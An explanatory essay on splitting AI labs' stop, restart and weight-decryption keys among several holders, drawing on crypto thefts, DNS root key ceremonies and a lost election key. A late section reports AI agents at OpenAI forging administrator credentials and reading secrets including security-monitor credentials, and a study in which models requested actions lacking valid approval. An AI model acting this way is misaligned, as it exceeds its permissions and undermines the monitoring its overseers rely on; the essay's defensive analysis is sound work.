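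Later pools had a six-month window in which they could be paused. In 2023, there was a theft from pools whose owners struggled to halt trading. *Payload PR*, a 2024 proposal to Balancer's members, concluded that pausing could have prevented all the losses. It introduced a new version of one type of pool with a four-year window, and made pausing and unpausing separate permissions. It also warned that somebody might coerce the people in charge into pausing the pools and revoking everyone else's right to unpause them. The older pools stayed as they were because their window had already closed.

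On November 3, 2025, thieves began draining Balancer's pools. Hypernative, a monitoring company, detected the first abnormal trades at 7:46 am UTC, according to the timeline in Rekt's *Balancer*. Its emergency controls acted within about 20 minutes of the first alert, and a minute later every pool of the newer version that Balancer could pause was frozen. Nobody could pause the older version. The theft mainly affected older pools that were past the window in which they could be paused, according to SecurityWeek's *DeFi Protocol Balancer Starts Recovering Funds Stolen in $128 Million Heist*.

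Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) reported same-day estimates of about $128 million in losses. *Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2*, by Xeonus and 0xDanko, says rescuers recovered about $8 million and another service recovered about $19.7 million, which it is returning separately.

No change of threshold would have helped the older pools, because even if every authorized person had been awake, honest and in agreement, they would have had nothing to sign. A lab could end up in the same position if it kept an old model running for a customer after retiring the key that signs its stop orders, or after the software that checks those orders had gone out of use. Both the key and the software have to keep working for at least as long as the model runs.

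People who can't stop just one part of a system may also shut down much more of it. About two hours into the theft, the operators of Berachain, a blockchain with an exchange built on Balancer's code, halted the entire blockchain, according to Rekt. A lab that couldn't stop one model might similarly have to shut down a whole cluster, including work unrelated to the emergency.

Balancer's emergency group now needs three of its seven signers to act, down from four. According to Balancer's *Emergency subDAO*, the lower threshold allows a faster response, and Balancer also took away a permission that could have done permanent damage in the wrong hands. Under the 2% and 10% assumed earlier, the change would cut the chance of blocking from 0.27% to 0.018% and raise the chance of abuse from 0.0005% to 0.026%. That looks like a good trade-off when the group can do only temporary harm. Balancer also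 replaced one signer to improve coverage across time zones, which makes blocking less likely without making abuse easier.

A quick pause can prevent a loss. In *Emergency Sub-dao Activity Q4 2024*, a report to Balancer's members, the emergency signers describe pausing a pool before an attacker could drain it. But a pause can also interfere with other people's precautions. *rsETH Exploit* reports that on April 18, 2026, the firm that manages Balancer's treasury received an alert about suspicious transfers elsewhere and prepared to withdraw money from Compound, a lending service. Within thirteen minutes of the alert, Compound had paused the markets concerned, and the money was stuck. AI labs have a similar problem because they use models to monitor other models. A stop order that covered every copy of a model could also switch off the monitors that run on it.

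### Ronin's nine keys

A signature threshold can give little protection when the keyholders aren't independent, as the theft from Ronin, a blockchain run by the game company Sky Mavis, shows. Ronin's bridge held users' money while they moved it between blockchains. It had nine computers called validators, and a withdrawal needed signatures from five of them. In March 2022 a thief obtained five signatures and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, according to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022). Blockworks valued the theft at roughly $625 million in *Sky Mavis’ Ronin Network Bridge Exploited for Over $625M*.

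Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, and Axie DAO, a separate organization, ran a fifth. In November 2021, Axie DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign some transactions on its behalf to help with a heavy load of users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. When the thief got into Sky Mavis's systems by deceiving one employee, that access was enough to obtain all five signatures, as Ronin's *Back to Building* explains.

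*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the "authority cut" as the smallest number of signers an attacker must compromise to get a false claim approved. It equals the threshold only if the signers control their credentials independently. Ronin had a threshold of five, but its authority cut was one.

If each of nine independent holders has a 2% chance of being corrupt, the chance that five of them are is roughly one in 2.7 million, but it is at least one in 50 if one company effectively controls five.

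Nine validators would have been plenty for Ronin if a different organization had run each one, so that no single company could sign for most of them. Ronin instead named the small number of validators as the root cause and raised the threshold from five to eight. The higher threshold did help against another theft of this kind, but it also let any two validators block every withdrawal, and Ronin had originally chosen five because some validators kept falling behind. Ronin later added validators and planned to reach 21 within three months, which helps to the extent that the new ones belong to different people.

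Nobody noticed the theft from Ronin for six days, until a user couldn't withdraw money. Ronin admits it had no proper system for monitoring large withdrawals. A lab would want every key holder, including those who didn't sign, to get an alert each time somebody uses the key to its weights.

### Multichain's shares in one account

Multichain, another service for moving money between blockchains, split its keys using multi-party computation, the family of methods that includes threshold signatures. According to the copy of Multichain's statement on Binance, several people operated the servers that held the shares, but all the servers ran under the personal cloud account of the company's chief executive, known as Zhaojun.

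Chinese police took Multichain's CEO, Zhaojun, from his home on May 21, 2023. The operators then found they had lost access to their servers, and nobody else on the team could get into the account. The service developed technical problems that the team couldn't initially fix because the usual signers were locked out, according to The Block's *Multichain ceases operations as CEO's sister is detained in China*. Multichain shut down after somebody withdrew more than $130 million without authorization in July, a figure reported in Blockworks' *Multichain*.

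The second table treated corruption and absence as separate accidents, each with its own shared cause. But at Multichain, both failures involved the same account. The team couldn't use the keys, and the money was still transferred out.

A lab's five key holders may store their shares on five devices in five countries, but if one administrator can reset all their logins, the lab effectively has one holder. To find such dependencies, the lab can list what each pair of holders has in common: employer, manager, login service, cloud account, phone maker, office, legal jurisdiction. Anything common to enough holders to reach the threshold deserves as much protection as the key itself.

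### Tests with scripted signers

Researchers have begun to test t-of-n approval for AI agents. Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, describes a system that halts an agent automatically, without a signature, when its behavior drifts too far from what its operators approved. If the system can't resolve the halt itself, a person has to sign a decision to resume, refuse or recalibrate, so the signing key is in effect a restart key. The signature covers both the decision and the evidence the system collected, so nobody can later attach the approval to a different incident.

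The multi-signer test used three simulated people, Alice, Bob and Carol, and seven situations with 1,000 events each:

| Situation | Result in all 1,000 events |
|---|---|
| One, two or three valid signatures, as many as the rule required (three situations) | Accepted |
| Fewer signatures than the rule required (two situations) | Rejected |
| One valid signature and one forged one, under a rule requiring two | Rejected |
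| The same person's signature counted twice, under a rule requiring two | Rejected |

This is good evidence that the program counts correctly, which matters because counting one person twice is an easy mistake to make. Another of Fernandez's tests shows that a serial number on each approval can prevent its reuse. The system accepted one signed approval 1,000 times without a check for repeats, but only once with the check.

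The results can't show whether a lab's key holders would behave well. Alice, Bob and Carol were pairs of keys in a script, so the test didn't cover people who are unavailable, afraid of their boss or corrupt in ways the script didn't include. Fernandez says that holders with stolen keys are out of scope for the basic scheme. The 100% rates follow from the cryptography, so running 7,000 events instead of seven adds little.

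The approvals in a separate experiment also came from a program. Of 3,812 halts, the system resolved 2,012 by itself and sent 1,800 for a signed decision. Under the default settings, the program approved a restart in all 1,800 cases. Under stricter settings, it approved 1,037, refused 727 and ordered recalibration in 36. Under both settings, every halt led to a properly signed decision or an automatic recovery, so a system can have a perfect record of signatures even if its approver never refuses a restart.

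Zhu and colleagues tested four language models as agents that need approval to act. In their tasks, the agent receives a claim, such as that a manager has approved an expense, and can ask a tool to act on it. The tool checks whether enough authorized signers have endorsed the claim. When the endorsement was invalid, two of the models still asked for the action in more than half the trials (52.1% for Nemotron and 54.2% for Llama), but the tool refused every time. A lab should likewise have the machine that restarts a model check the signatures itself, rather than rely on an AI agent to respect a missing approval.

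In another test, with Llama, false claims never got through while the number of compromised signers was below the authority cut, and always got through once it reached the cut. The tool can check who signed but not whether the claim is true, which matters just as much when honest signers have been deceived. There was also a sign that legitimate actions were being blocked, as Claude took the action in only 0.8% of the trials in which it was legitimate under a 2-of-3 rule. These were small synthetic tasks, so the figure is weak evidence about deployed systems, but it suggests that labs should check for blocked genuine approvals as carefully as they check for accepted false ones.

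### Who could hold the keys

The candidates for a lab's key holders differ in what they know, whom they answer to and how quickly they respond.

Executives are easy to reach, understand what a stop would cost, and can carry it out because staff are used to following their instructions. But they lose the most from stopping a profitable model, and their bonuses and reputations depend on restarting it. An executive could reasonably hold one of the stop keys. But if executives held enough keys to restart a model by themselves, dividing the keys would restrain them very little.

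The safety staff are probably the best judges of whether a model is dangerous, and some of them are on call at night, but executives can dismiss or reassign them. A lab could protect them by letting only the board replace a key holder, and by keeping a dismissed holder's key valid for stop orders until a successor takes over. The second protection, however, leaves an angry former employee with a key. Safety staff can also be too quick to stop a model they distrust or too attached to one they helped build.

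Directors have legal authority over the executives, so they are a natural choice to approve restarts. But they are slow to convene and mostly learn about the model from the people they are supposed to check. Their legal authority may also not be enough to withstand pressure. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. A director with a restart key would face similar pressure if refusing to sign put the company's future at risk.

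An outside auditor doesn't depend on the lab for promotion and can compare it with other labs. But the lab still pays the auditor, which may not want to lose a large client. An auditor that could be sued for a wrong decision may also refuse to sign anything in a hurry. If the auditor approves a restart and later has to judge whether it was sound, it will be auditing its own work. A lab could avoid this by giving the key to one firm and the audit to another.

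A government agency can know about threats that the lab doesn't, and it answers to the public for harm outside the company. It is also the only candidate that can back its decision with law. But it may use the key for other purposes, such as punishing a company that has criticized it. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models shows that a government can already force a stop without holding a key. A government share would add most when there is too little time to issue an order. Giving an agency enough shares to read the weights is harder to justify, because it could then copy a model that it had only been asked to help control.

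If one key holder is a foreign partner, such as a safety institute in an allied country, no single court order, arrest or raid can reach all the holders. The time difference also makes it more likely that somebody is awake. But a foreign holder may serve a foreign intelligence service, and the home government may forbid the arrangement. Another order like the one in June, which barred foreign nationals, could disqualify a foreign holder overnight. Limiting that holder to stop orders would avoid giving a foreign institution any access to the weights.

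Instead of letting any t of n holders act, a lab can require specific combinations, such as two insiders plus an auditor. Suppose four insiders and one auditor hold keys, with the same 2% and 10% chances as before, and a 1% chance that one cause corrupts all four insiders. Under a plain 3-of-5 rule, the insiders can act without the auditor, and the chance of abuse is about 1%. Requiring the auditor and two insiders lowers it to about 0.025%.

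Requiring the auditor's signature gives the auditor a veto and raises the chance of blocking from 0.86% to about 10%, because blocking is at least as likely as the auditor being unreachable. If either of two outside firms may sign, the chance of blocking falls to about 1.4% and the chance of abuse rises to about 0.05%. Even so, requiring an outside signature suits restarts and access to weights much better than emergency stops, because restarts and access can usually wait for a reply.

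## Lost keys and absent key holders

A restart can wait for a key holder who is asleep, but not for one who has permanently lost the key. Absences usually end by themselves, but lost shares add up, so a group can drop below its threshold without anyone noticing until it tries to act. IANA, which guards the signing key at the top of the internet's naming system, has published detailed plans for both absence and loss. The leading academic association of cryptographers needed every key share in its 2025 election and had to void the election after one was lost.

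### The root key of the internet's naming system

The domain name system (DNS) translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that computers can detect forged answers. The signatures form a chain that starts at the root zone, and each level authenticates the keys of the level below. A computer that checks the signatures therefore needs to know only the root zone's public key in advance. IANA, part of the nonprofit ICANN, holds the matching private key.

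IANA uses this root key at formal ceremonies, usually four a year, and lists them in *Root KSK Ceremonies*. The company Verisign signs the root zone from day to day with other keys, and IANA normally uses the root key to sign those keys. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) divides each quarter into nine slots of about ten days. One ceremony produces a signature for every slot, each valid for 21 days. Verisign can then work for a whole quarter without the root key, so the public doesn't notice if a ceremony starts a few days late.

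The root key is in HSMs at two sites, in California and Virginia. Several groups of people share control of it:

| Role | How many | What they hold | What limits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto officers | 7 per site | A key to a deposit box at the site, which contains a card for unlocking the HSM | They need an escort everywhere at the site |
| Recovery share holders | 7 in total | A share of the key that encrypts the backups | The backups stay at the sites |
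| Safe controllers | 2 per safe | The combination to one of the site's two safes | Nobody may know the combinations to both |
| Ceremony administrators | At least 2 per site | A guard key, which every deposit box needs as well as the officer's key | They can't enter the safe room without a witness |

Unlocking an HSM takes three of the site's seven officers, and rebuilding the backup key takes five of the seven share holders. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires both groups to come from outside ICANN and Verisign. It also publishes the single PIN used for all the smart cards, "11223344", so the PIN evidently protects nothing. IANA relies instead on controlling who can physically reach the cards. Even an ordinary signing needs at least nine people in the building.

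Staff write a script for each ceremony in advance, and IANA streams the event online. Internal and external witnesses attest that everyone followed the script. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), an account by one of the outside representatives, explains that their presence helps maintain public trust. In June, IANA (2026) announced that sixteen consecutive audits of the root key had found no exceptions.

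IANA's key custody is a good model for weight access and restarts but a poor one for emergency stops, because its policy only requires IANA to be able to hold a key ceremony at 30 days' notice. Also, no contract obliges the outside representatives to attend.

#### Backups that nobody can open alone

IANA encrypts copies of the root key with a storage master key and keeps them at each site on backup cards or small backup modules. It splits the storage master key into seven shares, which the share holders keep in bank deposit boxes or similar places. If every HSM at both sites broke, five share holders could rebuild the storage master key and decrypt the backups. A burglar who stole only the backups couldn't read them, and five dishonest share holders would still have to break into a site to get the backups. A lab could back up the master key for its weights in the same way.

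If shares are lost, IANA can issue a new set as long as the HSMs work. The policy calls for one recovery procedure if two to four shares are permanently lost and another if five or more are. Losing three already leaves too few to rebuild the key, so IANA presumably treats five separately because anyone who found them all would have enough to rebuild it.

### The safe that would not open

On February 11, 2020, the day before the 40th root KSK ceremony, staff in El Segundo, California, discovered during maintenance that they couldn't open one of the safes. In *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, Davies (2020) announced the first postponement in the ceremonies' ten-year history. IANA hired a specialist locksmith to drill out the lock (The Register, 2020). The work began on Friday morning and continued into Saturday. Davies (2020) then announced that the safe was open and that the ceremony would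 start at about midnight UTC, about three days late.

The broken lock delayed the ceremony even though no share was missing and the expected key holders had arrived. A 3-of-7 rule does not help if a single lock failure blocks access to the equipment or to all seven cards. IANA considered moving the ceremony to Culpeper, Virginia, where it had a complete replica of the site. That would presumably have taken longer to arrange, because an officer may serve only one site, and those who had traveled to California were assigned there. The delay caused no interruption, since the signatures were for the quarter beginning on April 1.

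A locksmith who can open a safe for IANA could, given enough time, also open it for a thief, so IANA's procedure requires the administrator and an internal witness to be present when anyone forces a safe. They check the contents, sign the logs and have the lock repaired or replaced. The cards and HSMs inside are in sealed, numbered bags, which should show whether anybody has touched them. These precautions don't prevent abuse, but they make it easy to detect.

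### Ceremonies during the pandemic

The next ceremony was due in Virginia in April 2020, when many of the officers could no longer travel. In slides for a workshop that June, IANA (2020) said it had designed its sites to work without the minimum number of outside representatives after a disaster, but had not properly defined "disaster". Staff had considered drilling open the officers' deposit boxes, as they had done with the boxes of two representatives who resigned. They had also considered leaving the root zone unsigned, which would have kept the naming system running without the protection of signatures.

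In March IANA had told the technical community that it might use three officers' credentials without the officers present, either by having them send in their keys or by drilling the boxes. Myasoedov (2020) objected that this would "shatter confidence" in the system of outside representatives. IANA chose the milder method. Four representatives transferred their credentials to IANA staff, who acted for them while they took part remotely, according to Kühne's published account. IANA held the ceremony in California, where its staff were, and postponed everything nonessential.

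Myasoedov had a point, because IANA's own staff had enough credentials during that ceremony to unlock an HSM, so the 3-of-7 rule no longer prevented IANA from acting alone. The representatives had agreed to this and could watch, which made secret abuse difficult. The exception also had to end, since a thief at Ronin used a permission that one organization had given another for a busy month and had not revoked. IANA's procedure now includes steps for replacing a deposit box's lock when someone else may have had access to the officer's key.

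#### Signing nine months ahead

IANA also signed enough keys to last nine months instead of three, so it would not need another exception in the summer. In February 2021, as Pavez (2020) had announced, it did the same with seven local staff in the room, under a contingency plan that ICANN's board had approved. It held only these two ceremonies between February 2020 and October 2021.

A thief could use signatures made in advance. IANA's policy allows extra ones only if there is reasonable doubt that later ceremonies can be held, and executives from both the root key operator and Verisign must approve. IANA then locks the extra signatures away and releases them as their dates approach.

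A lab's key holders could sign a stop order in advance and leave a copy in a sealed envelope at each data center, in case too few of them can be reached in an emergency. Whoever opened the envelope could stop the model without further approval, but could not restart it or read its weights. Signing a restart order in advance would be reckless, because the key holders would be approving the restart before anyone knew why the model had stopped.

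### The key change of October 2026

Keys also become unusable if the machines that check them haven't been updated to reflect a change. On October 11, 2026, IANA replaced the DNS root key for the second time. ICANN attributes the long wait since the 2018 change partly to the pandemic and partly to new HSMs, which required a new key. IANA had generated a replacement in 2023 but started again in 2024 with the new HSMs.

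The new key had been public since January 11, 2025. Computers that update their trusted keys automatically accept a new one only after seeing it for 30 days, and IANA gave them 21 months. According to ICANN's data, more than 95% of the reporting resolvers, the machines that look up names for users, had accepted the new key. The change went ahead on schedule. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry, relays ICANN's statement that it had received reports of some affected systems and was assessing them.

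Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* describes two such cases from user forums. An administrator wrote that servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older could no longer look up signed domains, which had stopped email delivery. An ASUS customer had a router whose software had only the old key.

These failures were easy to notice, and the owners of the affected systems complained within days. A machine that missed a change of stop key would keep running the model normally, and the lab would learn of the problem only when the machine failed to respond to a genuine stop order. A lab should therefore get confirmation from every machine before retiring an old stop key. IANA can also postpone or reverse its key change until it revokes the old key, which it plans to do on January 11, 2027. But keeping an old key valid for longer also gives anyone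 who has stolen it more time to use it.

### The cryptographers' lost election

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) elects its leaders online with Helios, a voting system that encrypts each ballot. In 2025 three trustees each held part of the key for decrypting the result, and the IACR's rules required all three to participate. After a month of voting to fill seven posts, one trustee could not produce their part, according to heise online's *WTF*.

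In its announcement, reproduced in the mailing-list message *When your security is too secure*, the IACR called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". It explained that it had chosen the 3-of-3 rule so that no two trustees could determine the outcome or read individual votes by themselves. With one part of the key gone, nobody could decrypt the tally, even though the ballots still existed.

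The IACR decided to hold the election again under a 2-of-3 rule, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025). Moti Yung, the trustee who lost the key, resigned, and the association appointed a replacement. Under the new rule, the votes can still be decrypted if one key is lost, but two dishonest trustees are now enough to read people's votes. That is the right choice for an association whose trustees are probably more likely to lose a key than to act dishonestly. The trustees were experts in cryptography, so a lab can't expect to avoid such losses just by choosing knowledgeable key holders.

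The IACR could repeat its election because the voters still knew whom they preferred. A lab that lost the only key to a model's weights would have to retrain the model at great expense, and would not get exactly the same model. If investigators needed the original model to find out why it had attacked somebody, the retrained one might not help them.

### Prime Trust's inaccessible wallet

Professional custodians lose keys too. Prime Trust, a Nevada company that stored cryptocurrency for other businesses, discovered in December 2021 that it couldn't access an old wallet that customers had been paying into. Nevada's financial regulator later told a court that the company had used customers' money to buy replacement cryptocurrency and meet withdrawals. Prime Trust filed for bankruptcy in August 2023.

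Encrypting data with a public key doesn't require the private key, so a lab that encrypts its checkpoints this way could lose the private key and go on saving them for a year, with every backup appearing to succeed. Cryptocurrency wallets have the same weakness, since deposits require only the public address and still work when nobody can take the money out. The lab has to decrypt a checkpoint to find out whether it can still read them.

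### Remedies and how people could abuse them

The simplest protection against loss is to create more shares than the threshold requires. However, each spare is another share that someone could steal, and spares no longer help once too many shares are lost. IANA therefore requires every recovery share holder to prove once a year that they still have their share.

A rough calculation shows how much such a check can help. Suppose a lab has a 3-of-5 rule and each holder has a 2% chance per year of losing their share, independently of the others. If nobody checks for ten years, each share has an 18% chance of being gone, and the chance that at least three are gone, leaving the key unusable, is 4.6%. If the lab checks every year and promptly replaces any missing shares, the chance of losing the key over the ten years falls to about 0.08%.

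An impostor could exploit the replacement procedure by reporting a share as lost and asking for a new one, or a thief could copy a share and then return it. IANA's procedure is to treat a share as compromised if it comes back without good evidence of who has had it. IANA also asks share holders to name an emergency contact who can help recover the share if the holder dies or can't be reached.

A backup of the whole key protects against the loss of any number of shares, but anyone who can use it can bypass the t-of-n rule. IANA's encrypted backups avoid this because opening them requires five share holders. If a lab instead kept an unencrypted copy of its master key in the chief executive's safe, the chief executive could use the key alone, even if the lab's policy required several people.

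With escrow, an outside institution such as a bank or law firm keeps a copy of the key and releases it under agreed conditions, for example if the lab goes bankrupt. This protects against a disaster that affects the entire company. But someone could obtain the key with a forged request, or a court could order the institution to release it. The lab can reduce these risks by depositing only an encrypted copy and giving other people shares of the key that decrypts it.

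Renewing the shares makes old ones useless, including lost ones, but a holder who misses the renewal may be left with a share that no longer works. IANA requires all seven share holders to attend when it issues new recovery shares. This makes it harder for staff to secretly give a share to an eighth person, but one absent holder can delay the renewal.

Key holders also retire, change jobs and die. IANA's published agendas show 14 replacements across 21 positions between May 2022 and November 2025. When an officer leaves, the outgoing and incoming officers check the deposit box together, and staff arrange a new lock. This protects the handover, but whoever picks the successors could still appoint enough friends to reach the threshold. A lab should therefore let the board or the remaining holders approve each appointment, and avoid replacing several people at once.

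#### Drills

Regular use reveals many faults before they matter. IANA's staff found the jammed safe because they were preparing for one of their quarterly ceremonies. A lab might go years without using a restart key, so it needs drills that test the people, devices and software a real restart would require.

To test the stop key, the lab could send a signed test order that every machine verifies and acknowledges but can't carry out. This would also reveal any machines that missed a key change. To test the decryption key, the lab could decrypt an old checkpoint in a protected environment and then destroy the decrypted copy. It should sometimes run a drill at night without warning, since a planned drill only shows that key holders can respond when they expect it.

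Drills create risks because they bring shares out of storage and accustom key holders to approving requests without much thought. Someone could also present a real restart order as a drill. Giving test orders a format that no machine will act on reduces this risk, as long as the approver's device clearly shows whether the order being signed is a test or real.

### What a lab loses with each key

A lab's keys differ in how badly it would miss them and in whether it could manage without them:

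| Lost key | Effect | Does cutting power help? |
|---|---|---|
| Decryption key | Running copies continue, but no machine can load the weights again | No, because it erases the last readable copies |
| Stop key | Machines no longer receive valid stop orders | Yes, where the lab or a cooperating cloud company controls the power |
| Restart key | A stopped model stays off | No |

Losing the decryption key affects both reading the weights and running them, and it is the only one of these losses that can permanently destroy the model. While a copy is still running, its memory contains the weights, and the lab may be able to save them by encrypting them with a new key. That requires software that can export the weights from a protected environment, which a thief could also use to steal them. If the model is dangerous, the lab may have to stop it anyway and lose the weights. The lab can avoid this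 choice by testing its backups before anything goes wrong.

If a lab loses its stop key, it can still stop the model by cutting the power, blocking network connections, canceling the jobs through the scheduler or refusing to renew the machines' licenses. These methods are cruder, and cutting the power may also halt unrelated work. If the machines are in another company's data center, the lab needs that company's help, so their agreed emergency procedure should work without the stop key. The lab can then create a new stop key and install its public half on every machine.

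Absent stop key holders during an attack are a more urgent problem than a stop key that the lab finds missing in a drill. Recovery shares in bank deposit boxes can't help in the first half hour of an attack, so the lab needs spare holders in several time zones or a fallback that the people on duty can use by themselves.

If a lab loses its restart key, a short precautionary shutdown can become an outage of days or weeks. Switching the power back on doesn't help, because the machines won't restart the model without a valid order. The lab can install a new public key, but anyone able to do this alone could also restart the model without approval. Replacing the key should therefore require at least as many approvals as a restart, from people who don't all depend on the devices that failed.

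Responders who doubt that they could restart a model used by hospitals may hesitate to stop it, even if every stop key works. Regular restart drills would give them less reason to hesitate.

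## When valid approvals carry the wrong command

A lab can carry out an action that no key holder meant to approve, even when every key is where it should be and every holder is available. A signature proves that a particular key signed a particular string of bytes, but not that the key's holder knew what the bytes meant. Key holders approve what a screen shows them, software turns their approval into an order, and a machine acts on the order. An intruder who alters the screen, the software or the machine can use genuine signatures for an action the holders didn't approve. Adding key holders doesn't help if they all depend on the same altered part.

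### What Bybit's signers saw

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $1.5 billion this way on February 21, 2025. The money was in a cold wallet, whose keys stay offline, and moving it took signatures from at least three people. The signers reviewed transactions on a website run by Safe, a separate company that makes widely used multisignature software. That day, the website showed them what appeared to be a routine internal transfer, according to NCC Group's *In depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*. The order they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet.

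Investigators traced the deception to Safe. The security company Sygnia concluded that the thieves had compromised a Safe developer's computer and used it to insert code aimed specifically at Bybit, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). DL News reported that Verichains, another security firm, independently reached the same conclusions, though nobody knew how the thieves had got into the developer's computer. The code went onto Safe's website on February 19 and did nothing until Bybit made a transaction almost 47 hours later, by the times in Coinspeaker's *Safe{Wallet} Under Fire*. Sikder's *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (2025) reported that the code was gone from the site two minutes after the theft.

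Bybit's signers used their own keys to sign for the thieves, who didn't have to steal any. Bybit required several people to sign, but they all relied on one website, so a single break-in got the thieves every signature they needed, as it had with Ronin's validators.

The signers had one more chance to notice, on the hardware device that held the key. *Behind the Bybit crypto theft*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that they approved without checking the full details there. The device may not have given them much to check. *Key Management & Operational Security for Crypto Payments* (2026), a guide from BlockSec, which sells security monitoring, explains that hardware wallets often display such orders as a long string of code. Approving an order in this form is called blind signing. The design seems more to blame than the signers, since hardly anyone could have spotted a change of ownership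 in such a string.

### Binance's signing service

On October 29, 2026, thieves took $6.3 billion from Binance, another exchange. They reached the software that signs payments, so they didn't have to deceive the people who approve payments.

According to Binance's incident report, summarized in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the attack took five months. In June an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the thieves had already learned what he did and whom he worked with. In September they used a fake job interview to infect a colleague's computer. On October 20 they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of systems belonging to two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script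 against the signing service. In four minutes, the script emptied five internet-connected wallets of 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency. The thieves then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies.

Binance's signing service worked as designed when it signed for the thieves. Heffernan (2026), in *Binance*, reported that the company had found no evidence of a leaked key by the next day, and that the analysis firm TRM Labs found that Binance's wallets had produced valid signatures on one blockchain after another.

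Commentators disagree about how much the AI tool mattered. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames employees who had AI write software for them. Ori Segal, a security executive interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, argues that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. Binance's chronology fits Segal's account better, since fake recruiters and infected downloads are old methods. But the AI tool was involved when the thieves moved from one engineer's computer to the wallet developers' systems. A lab that gives an internal AI assistant access to its developers' systems should therefore guard that assistant as closely as an administrator's account.

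Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that the unauthorized withdrawals went on for nearly four hours. A withdrawal cap, enforced by a system that the signing service couldn't override, would probably have reduced the loss. Heffernan similarly recommends deciding in advance what each key may authorize and checking this somewhere other than at the signer. A lab could cap the number of decryption keys that its key service releases in a day. The cap would have to be high enough for a full restart after a power failure, so a patient thief could still get some keys out.

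### Forged credentials at OpenAI

AI agents have also obtained a signing key and used it to give themselves authority. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents repeatedly gained administrator access to Artifactory, the internal service for software packages. In June, a flaw had led the service to issue an agent a correctly signed administrator credential. OpenAI reports that on July 13, agents obtained the key the service used to sign such credentials and forged one. The service accepted it, and the agents used it to list the service's users, groups and permissions.

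Six days later, agents running on a different internal model found the key material where the earlier agents had left it and used it to forge a new administrator credential. They didn't need to keep a hidden program running in the service, because they could forge another credential at any time. Microsoft had the same problem with its stolen key. Deleting the accounts an intruder created doesn't solve it unless someone also replaces the key.

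Also on July 19, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud service that stores passwords and keys, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. More than two and a half hours earlier, that tool had raised the alert that eventually led OpenAI to stop the runs, so the agents got the credentials too late to prevent the alert. Intruders who obtained such credentials before an alert might be able to silence it or send false readings, depending on what the credentials allowed.

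All this happened in a research environment. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or its products, and does not say that the agents obtained controls for stopping models across the company. The incident is still relevant to stop orders, because a signature shows which key made it but not who used the key. If a lab kept its stop key in an ordinary secrets service, beside the passwords for its alarms, an attacker could steal both in one break-in.

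### Showing key holders what they sign

Most of the published defences try to show approvers the command in a way that an intruder can't alter. BlockSec recommends signing devices with screens large enough for a full summary, written as readable text such as "transfer 1,000 USDC" plus the recipient's address instead of raw code. It also advises comparing the details, including the type of operation, in at least two independent tools. Bybit's signers expected a transfer, so they might have stopped if the screen had plainly stated that they were approving a change to the wallet itself.

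AI labs should find this easier than cryptocurrency companies do. A blockchain order can trigger almost any program, so it is hard to describe briefly, but a lab needs only a handful of orders. The table gives invented examples of how an altered screen could misrepresent them.

| What the screen shows | What the holders sign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A drill that stops nothing | A real order to stop every model | A wrongful shutdown |
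| Restart the repaired model | Restart the version that caused the emergency | The danger returns |
| Decrypt an old checkpoint for investigators | Decrypt the newest model for another machine | Theft of the weights |
| A routine update to the approval software | A new list of key holders | The intruder can approve everything afterwards |

The last row is closest to what happened at Bybit, and it does the most lasting damage.

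The device should sign the text it displays, and the machine that carries out the order should act on that same text. If the order also contains a separate block of code for the machine, an intruder can leave the text alone and change the code. A fixed program can produce a standard sentence for each kind of order, with the model, scope, serial number and expiry date filled in.

Even readable text can mislead if a name points to the wrong file. In July, agents got Artifactory to store their software under the name of a trusted package, though OpenAI found no evidence that another workload ran it. Similarly, an order to restart a model by name could start the wrong model if someone had swapped the file. The order therefore needs a hash of the weights as well as a name. People can't tell which model a hash identifies by reading it, so the signing device has to look it up in a register of approved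 models, which the lab must protect.

If every key holder buys the same device and installs the same update, their displays aren't independent, and one corrupted update can mislead them all, as Bybit's signers were misled. Using two makes of device would reduce that risk, but it would also mean more software to maintain and more ways for a holder to get stuck during an emergency. Even an accurate display doesn't verify the reason for an order, so someone who fakes evidence of an attack can get honest key holders to sign a stop order that is displayed correctly.

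### Separate networks and administrators

BlockSec advises keeping the signing service physically isolated from the software that creates requests and from the website that displays them. It also recommends that an outside party check transactions, because a company whose systems have been compromised would otherwise be checking them against false information from those same systems. In a lab, one team might run the approval software and another might run a separate service that displays the orders, with no administrator able to change both.

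Systems that look separate on a diagram may be connected in practice. The workloads in OpenAI's evaluations had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared service that did. OpenAI now uses two layers of network isolation, one around each workload and one around the cluster, and says that each security objective needs several independent controls. It also expects capable models to attack the controls. A lab checking its approval path should look for shared services such as the login system, the secrets store and the tool that installs updates, any of which could connect systems that are meant to be separate.

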